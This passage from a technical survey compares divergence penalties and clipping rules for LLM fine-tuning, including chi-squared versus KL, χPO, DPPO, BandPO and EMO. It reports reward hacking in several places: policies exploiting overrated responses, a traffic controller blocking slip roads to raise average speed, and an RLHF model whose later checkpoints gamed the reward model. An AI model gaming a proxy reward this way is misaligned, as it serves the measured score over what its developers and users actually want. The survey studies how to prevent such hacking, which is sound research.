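| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.999 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the best β for each, the true reward is 0.63 with reverse KL and 0.94 with chi-squared, so chi-squared's advantage does not come merely from a stronger penalty. A response's probability grows exponentially with its score under reverse KL but linearly under chi-squared. With chi-squared, the good response can therefore displace the wrong one before the overrated response takes over, although chi-squared also fails if β is small enough.

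Total variation does worst because all the probability that moves goes to the overrated response, and the true reward never rises above the reference model's 0.29.

Chi-squared does better in this example because the exploit is rare. If a reward model overrates a style that already makes up 30% of the reference model's responses, a policy can use that style for every response with a chi-squared divergence of only 2.3.

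### Errors with heavy tails

The heavy-tail construction of Kwa and colleagues raises the probability of a score above t to c/t, with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. To calculate its chi-squared divergence, suppose that the reference model scores above t with probability t^(−a), where a is greater than 1 so that the average score exists.

The construction multiplies the probability of these high scores by c·t^(a−1). Chi-squared averages the square of that factor over the reference model, which gives approximately

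t^(−a) × c² t^(2a−2) = c² t^(a−2).

The average score rises by about ca/(a − 1), however large t is. With c = 10, the figures are as follows.

| Tail | Rise in average score | Chi-squared at t = 1,000 | Chi-squared at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 15 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| a = 1.5 | 30 | about 3 | 0.1 |

When a is above 2, the chi-squared divergence grows with t, so the exploit stops working. The scores then have finite variance, so the bound σ√χ² also rules out every other exploit that gets a large gain from a small divergence. When a is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the chi-squared divergence shrinks to zero, as the KL divergence does. When a is exactly 2, this policy's chi-squared divergence stays near c², but the variance is still infinite, and a policy that spreads its extra probability over many thresholds can gain without limit.

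Total variation fails for every a, because the policy moves only about c/t of probability. A Wasserstein penalty can block the exploit for any tail, but only if reaching a very high score always requires moving probability correspondingly far.

### χPO changes one line of DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned the chi-squared penalty into a method for learning from a fixed set of comparisons. Their penalty is β times the sum of reverse KL and half of chi-squared. The slope of its generator is φ(u) = u + log u, which replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss:

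−log σ(β φ(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β φ(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

The KL term keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation requires. Any positive weight on it gives the same guarantee. χPO also clips the difference inside σ to twice the largest possible reward.

Suppose again that β is 0.1 and that two responses differ in reward by 1, so their values of φ must differ by 10. If the rejected response stays at its reference probability, DPO has to make the preferred one about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability instead, χPO cuts the rejected one to 1/8,100 of its reference probability, which is not far from DPO's 1/22,000. χPO therefore mainly limits how much the policy can raise a response's probability and does little to limit how much it can lower one.

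The guarantee uses a measure of coverage, C, which is the average of π/π_ref over a policy's own responses. It equals 1 + χ². When C is large, the dataset contains few responses like the ones the policy writes. C is 1,000 for a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, but only 8.3 for best-of-16 sampling.

Methods such as DPO may need an amount of data that grows with the largest C of any policy the model can represent. Even if the data covers a good policy well, the learner may prefer a poorly covered one whose reward it has overestimated. For χPO, the requirement grows only with the C of the policy it has to match. With a well-chosen β and n comparisons, its average reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

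√(C · log(number of candidate policies)/n).

In the proof, the chi-squared penalty offsets the amount by which the learner may overrate its own policy, σ_e√χ². The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, R, because it contains the factor e^(2R), which is 7.4 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. The best β depends on C, which is unknown, and choosing β without knowing C makes the bound grow with C instead of √C.

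Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses. In a version with 100 comparisons, a safe response has a reference probability of 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.005 each; one earns 1 and the other earns 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability of 0.49 and earns 0. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then mistake the rare response that earns 0 for the best one.

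If it does, and β is 0.1, DPO's optimal policy gives the rare bad response 60% of its probability and earns 0.20, less than the reference model's 0.255. It also lowers the probability of the safe response, although the data supported it. χPO's optimal policy gives the bad response 3% and earns 0.47. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.22, DPO would earn 0.42, closing much of this gap. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no β works for DPO.

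They tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

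χPO is far more forgiving of long training and a small β. Its best result is no better than DPO's, however, because the difference of 0.7 points is well within the standard errors. The comparison at equal β also favours χPO, whose penalty is twice as strong for small changes and grows much faster for large ones. Its policies stayed closer to the reference model in KL, so the experiment does not show which method does better at the same distance.

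### Later tests of χPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tested χPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On Reddit summaries judged by a gold reward model, with β set to 0.01, χPO was the only existing method they tried that resisted overoptimisation. Adding an SFT loss to DPO, for example, did not prevent it.

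The results for chat at β = 0.05 were less favourable. The table shows GPT-4's judgements on three tests.

| Method | Anthropic-HH, win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

χPO beat DPO on one test and lost on two. At a moderate β, where DPO did not collapse, the extra caution seems to have cost some quality.

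Nguyen and colleagues propose IS-DPO, which keeps DPO's logarithm but multiplies each pair's loss by the ratios π/π_ref of its two responses, up to a cap. Pairs that the current policy has become unlikely to generate therefore count for little, which has an effect similar to early stopping. IS-DPO also resisted overoptimisation on the summaries, so replacing the KL penalty is not the only way to protect against it.

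The guarantee for χPO does not cover all of these tests. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that developers often train on responses from other models. For their AlpacaEval and MT-Bench tests, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a common dataset with responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. If the data came from other models, a response that is common under the reference model may be absent from the dataset, and the chi-squared distance from the reference model no longer measures how uncertain that response's reward is.

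Barla and colleagues instead measure the uncertainty by how much several models differ. Their method, PEPO, trains DPO-like models on separate parts of the data. After an adjustment for each prompt, it gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the models assigns. A response to which only one model gives a high probability therefore stays unlikely. They prove a guarantee like χPO's without assuming where the data came from, though only for a finite set of prompts and responses. PEPO improved on DPO for models with 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters.

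### Correlated proxies and the states a policy visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies chi-squared to reinforcement learning in general. It defines a proxy as a measured reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference model. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. An improvement that is smaller than hoped therefore isn't reward hacking, and neither is the result of optimising a score that wasn't positively correlated with the true reward to begin with.

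One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few self-driving cars, with the goal of shortening everyone's journeys. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, under ordinary driving, it rises as journey times fall. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the slip roads, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

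Their main theorem follows from the chi-squared bound. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a noise term that also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Optimisation can raise the average noise by at most √χ², so

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

For example, if r is 0.6 and the policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a chi-squared of 1, its true reward rises by at least a third of a standard deviation. The bound suggests maximising the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy (one with a higher r) needs a weaker penalty.

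Here χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of situations and actions that each policy produces over time. A penalty on actions alone can miss small changes whose effects build up. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a bound like theirs. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the policy does not affect which prompt it receives. They would differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

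The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, at the best penalty strength for each method. For visited states, it shows the better of two versions, one comparing states alone and the other comparing states with actions. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visited states | Chi-squared, visited states |
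|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Penalising visited states instead of actions usually mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. On glucose control, penalising states raised the KL result from −73.4 to −48.9, and switching to chi-squared then added 1.3. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the spread across KL's seeds (0.27). Each method used its best penalty strength β, which is fairer than giving them all the same β, but finding the best β required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

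The theorem also provides little assurance about policies far from the reference model. Chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1, so at a KL of 10 nats, √χ² is at least 148. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the bound would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy reward rose by at least about 65 standard deviations. In RLHF experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalty strengths as low as a ten-thousandth of the proxy's standard deviation, which would match the theorem's recommended value only for an almost perfect proxy.

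A high correlation can also be misleading in RLHF. A reward model may correctly give higher scores on easy prompts, where answers are better, yet rank the answers to each prompt badly. The correlation over all prompts would then be high, but the policy can change only its answers, not the prompts.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that both penalties on visited states failed. For each of four gridworlds, it compared a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. It then tested whether any λ would make the flawed reward minus the penalty rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. The table gives the percentage of ten seeds in which such a λ existed. Soft-Q policies choose better-rated actions more often, while ε-greedy policies take the best-rated action except when they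 occasionally act at random.

| Policy type and distance | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-Q, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the best policy is as far from the starting policy as the hacking policy is, no distance penalty can make the best policy score higher, because the hacking policy has the higher measured reward. But the test compared only three finished policies, and training with the penalty might find another policy that improves on the starting one without hacking.

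### Staying where the reward model has data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distance from the reference model with a rule based on the reward model's training data. The reward model keeps its ability to predict the next token and is trained to do so on the responses in that data. Its predictions determine whether a token is "supported", meaning that it could follow the preceding text in the data. Because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, the rule needs a cutoff in practice.

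The method, BSPO, changes the value estimates that PPO uses to evaluate each token. After an unsupported token, it sets the estimate to the lowest possible value. It doesn't change the estimates for supported tokens, so the policy can raise the probability of a supported response by any factor without penalty. Chi-squared, by contrast, penalises every departure from the reference model, including moves towards responses that the reward model scores accurately.

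Dai and colleagues tested whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy by comparing the policy's responses with the initial model's. The reward model agreed with a larger gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were supported, but on only 58.1% when they were not, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported tokens became much more common as ordinary training began to overoptimise.

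They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes. Most of the existing methods overoptimised, including PPO with a KL penalty and methods that combine several reward models. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising, even at KL distances where the KL-penalised policies' scores had already declined. They did not compare BSPO with a chi-squared penalty.

BSPO guarantees convergence to the supported policy that the reward model rates highest, which may not be the best of the supported policies. In the example with the overrated response, the data could easily include a response with a reference probability of 0.01. BSPO would then let the policy write it every time, whereas chi-squared would restrain the policy. The data may also lack any suitable response to an unusual prompt.

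### Noisy estimates and lost rare answers

Chi-squared is hard to estimate because rare, very large ratios dominate it. In the heavy-tailed example with a = 3 and t = 1,000, the policy has a chi-squared of 100,000, all of it from 1% of its responses. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate would be close to zero. KL depends on the same rare responses, but it takes the logarithm of their ratios, so missing them causes an error of only about 0.15 nats.

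Long responses make this worse because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 100 tokens is only 10% more likely than under the reference model, the whole response is about 13,800 times as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid multiplying ratios by training a network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, but they must then exponentiate its output, so an error of 1 there changes the penalty by a factor of 2.7. Capping large ratios reduces the noise, but it also weakens the penalty on the responses that chi-squared is supposed to discourage.

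The other drawback of chi-squared is that it suppresses rare good responses as strongly as rare exploits. Suppose only one response earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the reference model gives that response once in a thousand samples. With a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy gives it half the time at β = 0.145. With half of chi-squared as the penalty, β would have to be 0.002 for the same result, which would also weaken the penalty on every exploit. In RLVR with a reliable checker, a chi-squared penalty would therefore suppress rare correct answers even though the checker rewards few wrong ones.

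## Does training enforce the distance that the objective names?

Even the reverse KL, like chi-squared, is hard to estimate, because computing it exactly over whole responses would mean summing over every text the model could write. Training code instead takes responses sampled from the policy, estimates the divergence at each token and adds up the estimates. At each position it could compare the whole vocabulary, or only the most likely tokens, as some distillation and Sinkhorn methods do. Reinforcement learning code usually uses only the sampled token.

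These shortcuts can make a penalty labelled reverse KL act as a forward KL penalty, or as no penalty at all, depending on where the code adds the estimate.

### Two estimates of the reverse KL

Write ρ for π_ref/π at the sampled token. The two common estimators are

k1 = −log ρ

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

ρ averages 1 over tokens drawn from the policy, so k1 and k3 both average to the reverse KL. k1 is negative whenever the sampled token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, while k3 is never negative. When the policy is close to the reference model, the ρ − 1 term added in k3 cancels most of the noise.

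In the earlier example with four tokens, moving one percentage point of probability from cat to kitten gave a reverse KL of 0.00100 nats. With a single sampled token, the k1 estimator of this value has a standard deviation of 0.046, and the k3 estimator has a standard deviation of 0.0037. For policy A, which moved eighty points, k3 is noisier than k1, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.4 respectively.

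### The gradient depends on where the estimate goes

Training follows the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of a quantity can still give a bad estimate of its gradient. A change in the model's parameters affects the average of an estimate k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each text, and it changes how often the policy writes that text:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

Developers who add k to the loss get only the first term, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step, while those who subtract k from the reward get only the second. *A Comedy of Estimators* works out the consequences for both estimators and tests all four combinations of estimator and placement.

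| Estimator and place | What training minimises on average | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | stable |
| k1 in the loss | nothing | unstable at some penalty strengths |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable |
| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | collapse |

With k1 in the loss, the term's gradient at each token is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities sum to one. The term therefore adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model, whatever the value of β. With k1 in the reward, the gradient omits ∇log π, but it is still correct on average because the omitted term averages to zero.

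The gradient of k3 is (1 − ρ)∇log π. Averaging over the policy turns the weight πρ into π_ref, which leaves −Σ π_ref ∇log π, the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO popularised this version, so its "reverse KL" penalty has the expected gradient of a forward KL at each token, although the text is sampled from the policy. If an experiment used GRPO's original loss, a result reported for reverse KL may therefore be a result for this token-level forward KL.

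Policy A illustrates the problem with putting k3 in the reward. It gives cat a probability of 0.05, down from 0.85 in the reference model, so the penalty should make cat more likely again. When the policy samples cat, k1 is −2.83, and subtracting it from the reward gives a bonus. But k3 is 13.17, which gives a penalty much larger than the 1.89 for kitten, so training makes cat even less likely. On average, putting k3 in the reward favors increasing the policy's forward KL, which has no upper limit as a token's probability approaches zero. The paper attributes the collapse to high bias and noise, but the sign of the forward KL term may be enough to explain it.

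Putting k3 in both places restores the correct gradient, since the two forward KL terms cancel.

### Effects on stability and accuracy

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β tested. The two stable versions were k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better accuracy. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative improvement averaged 6% on maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on maths and 4% on the science questions.

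A run with k3 in both places also beat k3 in the loss alone. This suggests that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

Part of the gap could come from the sampling temperature. The tests used temperature 1, and k3 in the loss left the policy with higher entropy, as expected from a forward KL. A lower temperature might narrow the gap, as it did in Zucchet and Linderman's distillation experiments. Lower values of β also gave better results with both versions. The comparison at equal β does not show how each version would perform at its own best β.

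On a code reasoning task, the model did best with no penalty. But when the training text came from the policy 5, 10 or 20 steps earlier, a model trained without a penalty became unstable, and either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it at β = 0.005. None of the four combinations gives the exact gradient on such old text, so the penalty that helped here was not the one that the objective specifies.

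### PPO's clipping tests a single token

Old text is also the reason for limiting how far each update moves from μ, the policy that wrote the batch. Multiplying out the average over tokens drawn from μ gives

½ E_μ[|π/μ − 1|] = ½ Σ μ |π/μ − 1| = ½ Σ |π − μ|,

which is the total variation. Clipping applies its limit, ε, to |π/μ − 1| for a single token drawn from μ.

The check allows much larger absolute changes in probability for common tokens than for rare ones. Suppose ε is 0.2 and training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.003. The ratio is 3, so clipping blocks any further increase, although the probability has risen by only 0.002. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, which is inside the band. Training may therefore lower that probability further, even though it has already fallen by 0.19, which is 95 times the first token's change.

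The ratio can also leave the band before any update. Most systems generate text with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences between the two mean that the same parameters produce slightly different probabilities. Qi and colleagues show that these differences make the ratio very volatile for rare tokens but barely affect the absolute change in probability.

### Limiting the change in probability

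Their replacement, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), blocks an update only if it would move the token's probability further from μ and the divergence between π and μ at that position already exceeds a threshold δ. In the simplest version, the divergence is |π − μ| for the sampled token. This equals the total variation after lumping all other tokens together, so it can underestimate the true total variation. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens gave similar results.

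With δ = 0.15, the rare token in the example passes and the common one does not. But most of their large experiments used δ = 0.2, which would also allow the common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80. The rule also does not limit how far a token can fall if its probability under μ is below δ, so training can remove such a token completely in one batch.

Qi and colleagues derive the limit from a lower bound on the improvement:

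J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

J is the average reward, L is the improvement estimated from the old text, ξ is the largest absolute reward, T is the maximum number of tokens, and D is the largest total variation at any position. With ξ = 1, T = 1,000 and D = 0.2, the deduction is about 80,000, but a reward between 0 and 1 can improve by at most 1. The theorem supports limiting total variation, but the thresholds in use are based on experiments.

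One of these experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Training without any limit collapsed, even at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶, while DPPO reached nearly 100%. DPPO also collapsed when Qi and colleagues measured the distance from probabilities recomputed by the training program, a common practice, instead of from those of the program that generated the text.

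To find the updates responsible, they then started from unlimited training and blocked only those that had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a response with a below-average reward. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, and blocking them prevented the collapse. This fits the example above, since ratio clipping allows the largest absolute falls in probability for common tokens.

Clipping rare tokens mainly slows learning. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which can start a new step in an argument. Removing the clipping limit for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training more efficient.

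In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with better scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition. Qi and colleagues also varied GRPO's upper clipping limit on the larger model, and every DPPO setting they tried beat every GRPO setting. But they only partly tuned the GRPO baseline, because they kept its lower limit at 0.2. Their own analysis had found that loosening the lower limit for rare tokens did more to speed up learning.

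### Replacing the cutoff with a smooth penalty

DPPO stops an update at the threshold but does nothing to bring the token back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, multiply each token's gradient by

1 − |π − μ|/δ

when the update moves away from μ, and by 1 + |π − μ|/δ when it moves back. The push weakens gradually, reaches zero at the boundary and reverses beyond it. Their method, DRPO, corresponds to a penalty on the squared change in probability, weighted by the size of the advantage. The weighting keeps the boundary in the same place for large and small advantages, and removing it made training unstable.

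Penalties based on KL and total variation from μ both did worse than DRPO. Computing these penalties on sampled tokens again changes their effect. The KL penalties produce a boundary that depends on π/μ, so they again treat rare and common tokens unevenly. The gradient of the sampled total variation penalty has only two possible weights, so it reflects the direction in which a token's probability has moved but not how far. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DRPO stayed ahead across a range of KL settings, so a poorly chosen penalty strength doesn't explain the KL result there.

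Across six combinations of model and numerical precision, DRPO matched or beat the best alternative. DRPO needed less tuning than DPPO, whose threshold Yao and colleagues tuned in two of these settings. On a 30-billion-parameter model in ordinary precision, DRPO beat DPPO at its best threshold, 0.15. When both training and generation used 8-bit numbers, DRPO did about as well as DPPO at its best threshold, 0.6.

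The reported δ of 12.5 for DRPO is puzzling because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Under the published formula, the boundary would be unreachable and every weight would lie between 0.92 and 1.08. Either the code defines δ on another scale, or the smooth penalty did very little and the comparison is mostly between limited and unlimited training. Unlimited training did well in some of the six settings but lost accuracy during training in three.

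### Clipping bounds that depend on probability

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, keep clipping but calculate the band from a divergence. For a token with probability p under μ, they ask how large or small its ratio r can become while the whole distribution stays within an f-divergence of δ. The divergence is smallest when all other tokens change by a common factor, so the bounds are the two solutions of

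p f(r) + (1 − p) f((1 − rp)/(1 − p)) = δ.

For total variation, this gives 1 ± δ/p, the same limit as DPPO's. For chi-squared, it gives 1 ± √(δ(1 − p)/p). KL has no closed-form solution, so the code solves for the limits numerically. If a solution would require a probability below 0 or above 1, the method uses a probability of 0 or 1 instead.

The BandPO experiments limit the KL divergence from μ to π to 0.05. Under this limit, a token with probability 0.001 can rise to about 0.054, while a token with probability 0.99 can fall only to about 0.92. BandPO allows the first change in the earlier example and blocks the second.

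The table shows average accuracy and Pass@32 over three sets of competition problems. "Wider clipping" raises GRPO's upper limit to 1.28.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO, wider clipping | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.4 / 57.4 | 39.5 / 58.7 | 40.4 / 62.5 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6 / 32.6 | 20.5 / 40.6 | 22.0 / 42.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0 / 66.8 | 48.4 / 66.7 | 51.4 / 67.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1 / 65.0 | 46.6 / 67.5 | 47.4 / 67.9 |

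On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO also kept the policy's entropy about ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did. Under the fixed bands, about a fifth of all clipping came from rare tokens hitting the upper limit, and BandPO nearly eliminated this kind of clipping.

BandPO's accuracy gains over wider clipping are small, and the tuning was one-sided. Li and colleagues tried three KL limits for BandPO on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models but kept the baselines' bands fixed. With KL limits of 0.03 and 0.10, the smaller model averaged 20.4 and 20.3, no better than with wider clipping. The larger model scored higher than both baselines at all three limits.

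### Limits that vary along the response

An early token affects everything that follows, but the rules above apply the same limit at every position. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes CPPO, which makes two changes to DPPO. One multiplies the total variation at each position by a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, so a threshold of 0.15 effectively rises to about 0.19 by the last token.

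CPPO also keeps a running budget. At each token, the weighted divergence may not exceed

δ + δ_b W − S,

where S is the weighted divergence so far, W is the sum of the weights so far and δ_b is the average that the budget allows. If δ is 0.15, δ_b is 0.015 and the first 100 tokens have each moved by 0.016, the allowance at the next token is about 0.15 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 0.05 (treating the early weights as 1). Many small changes can thus use up room that DPPO would still grant.

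On four Qwen3 models, CPPO beat DPPO by 1.9 to 5.6 points on three years of AIME problems. The largest gain, from 49.2 to 54.8, came with the largest model and the longest responses, where early changes can affect the most text. Shuffling the weights among positions lowered the scores, so the order of the limits matters.

Both methods used the same δ. This isolates the effect of the new rules at that threshold but does not show how CPPO compares with a separately tuned DPPO. That comparison is needed because CPPO both tightens and loosens the limits, and because the best DPPO threshold varied fourfold between two precision settings in the experiments by Yao and colleagues.

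### Penalising the variance of the ratio

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces clipping with a limit on the average of (π/μ − 1)², applied through a penalty whose strength adjusts during training. The paper derives this as a small-change approximation to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the average is exactly the chi-squared divergence from μ, so it behaves like chi-squared rather than Jensen-Shannon when changes are large.

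The method, R²VPO, does not discard the gradient of a token with a large ratio, and it can reuse text generated by several earlier policies. The paper reports average relative gains of up to 17% over clipping methods on maths, using about half as much generated text.

But R²VPO's penalty still depends on the ratio. The squared term is 4 when the rare token in the earlier example rises from 0.001 to 0.003, but only 0.037 when the common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. R²VPO therefore softens clipping without correcting the imbalance that DPPO addresses. Yao and colleagues found that SPO, a related method with a squared penalty on the ratio, was often unstable, especially at low precision. R²VPO's adjustable strength may help it avoid this instability. A direct comparison with DPPO or DRPO would be more informative than another comparison with clipping.

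### Training without a reference penalty

The published objectives of DPPO, DRPO and CPPO contain no distance from the reference model, and R²VPO explicitly omits it to concentrate on task reward. DAPO also drops the term, but BandPO keeps it. *A Comedy of Estimators* gives two reasons for dropping the term. Doing so lets the policy explore further, and it saves memory because the penalty requires a second model to score every response. The paper also notes that Prime-RL, an open-source training library, appears to have removed its KL loss.

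A fine-tuning objective can include an explicit distance without using a reference model. According to Yao and colleagues, Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes have no reference model but penalise the squared logarithm of π/μ, which keeps the policy being trained, π, close to μ, the policy that generated the text.

Such limits slow the policy's movement but don't cap the total distance, because μ moves with the policy. Under DPPO with δ = 0.15, a token's probability could fall from 0.99 to almost zero over seven batches without the change in any batch exceeding the threshold. The total distance depends on the learning rate, the length of training and how much the policy must change to raise its reward. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning stayed fairly close to the starting model without a KL penalty, so these factors can restrain the policy substantially.

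With a learned reward model, limiting each update is a poor substitute for limiting the total distance. Qi and colleagues also used DPPO for RLHF on a 4-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. By step 450, the reward model's score had climbed further, from 51 to 70, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval. They identified this as reward hacking and reported the result from step 150.

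## Can a distance take the meaning of words into account?

Unlike a KL penalty, a Wasserstein distance can penalize moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" less than moving it from "cat" to "table", but it needs a distance between every pair of tokens. Google's Gemma models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or about 33 billion pairs, so nobody can set these distances by hand.

Researchers usually compute the costs from token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model learns for each token. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so "glad" lies near "happy". The cost of a swap can be the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two embeddings or their cosine distance, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. With either measure, replacing a word with a near-synonym has a low cost.

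### EMO, an early version for supervised fine-tuning

In *EMO*, Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) applied this idea to learning from examples. They objected that SFT treats every token other than the one in the example as equally wrong, even a synonym. They measured the distance between two tokens as the cosine distance between the tokens' vectors in the output layer of a pre-trained model, and kept these distances fixed during training.

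Solving for the cheapest transport plan takes a number of steps that grows slightly faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. Ren and colleagues instead use the plan P(y, y′) = π(y) q(y′), where q is the distribution of the data. This plan is valid but not always the cheapest, so its cost is an upper bound:

W(π, q) ≤ Σ π(y) q(y′) c(y, y′).

With a single training example, q gives all its probability to one token, y*. Only one valid plan then exists, so the bound is exact and equals Σ π(y) c(y, y*), the average cost of turning the model's tokens into the right one.

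Averaged over many examples, however, this loss favours a single token. Suppose 40% of examples continue the same text with "cat", 30% with "kitten" and 30% with "table", and the three words lie at 0, 0.2 and 1 on a line, as before. A model that always writes "kitten" has an average loss of 0.32, against 0.36 for "cat" and 0.64 for "table". Minimising this loss alone would therefore produce a model that always writes "kitten". Ren and colleagues recognise the problem for any q that spreads its probability over several tokens. In practice, they add the ordinary SFT loss and rescale the transport term to the same size, which preserves some variety but still favours tokens close to other likely ones.

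A small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on six collections of text averaged 83.7 with EMO and 77.5 with SFT on Mauve, which scores how closely output resembles human writing on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-7B, tuned on Wikipedia articles, averaged 79.0% on eight language tests with EMO, 75.4% with SFT and 76.4% with TaiLr, the method based on total variation. With instruction data written by GPT-4, EMO raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 59.3% to 70.3%. With a more advanced instruction dataset, the gain was only 2.6 points.

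Another experiment suggests a source for some of the improvement. Ren and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from a larger model and measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The larger model's perplexity on the tuned model's text was 114.5 after SFT and 55.9 after EMO. But the tuned model's own perplexity on held-out text was higher after EMO (74.9) than after SFT (70.1). Ren and colleagues attribute this increase to EMO taking plausible alternatives into account, but a model that concentrates on typical words would show the same pattern.

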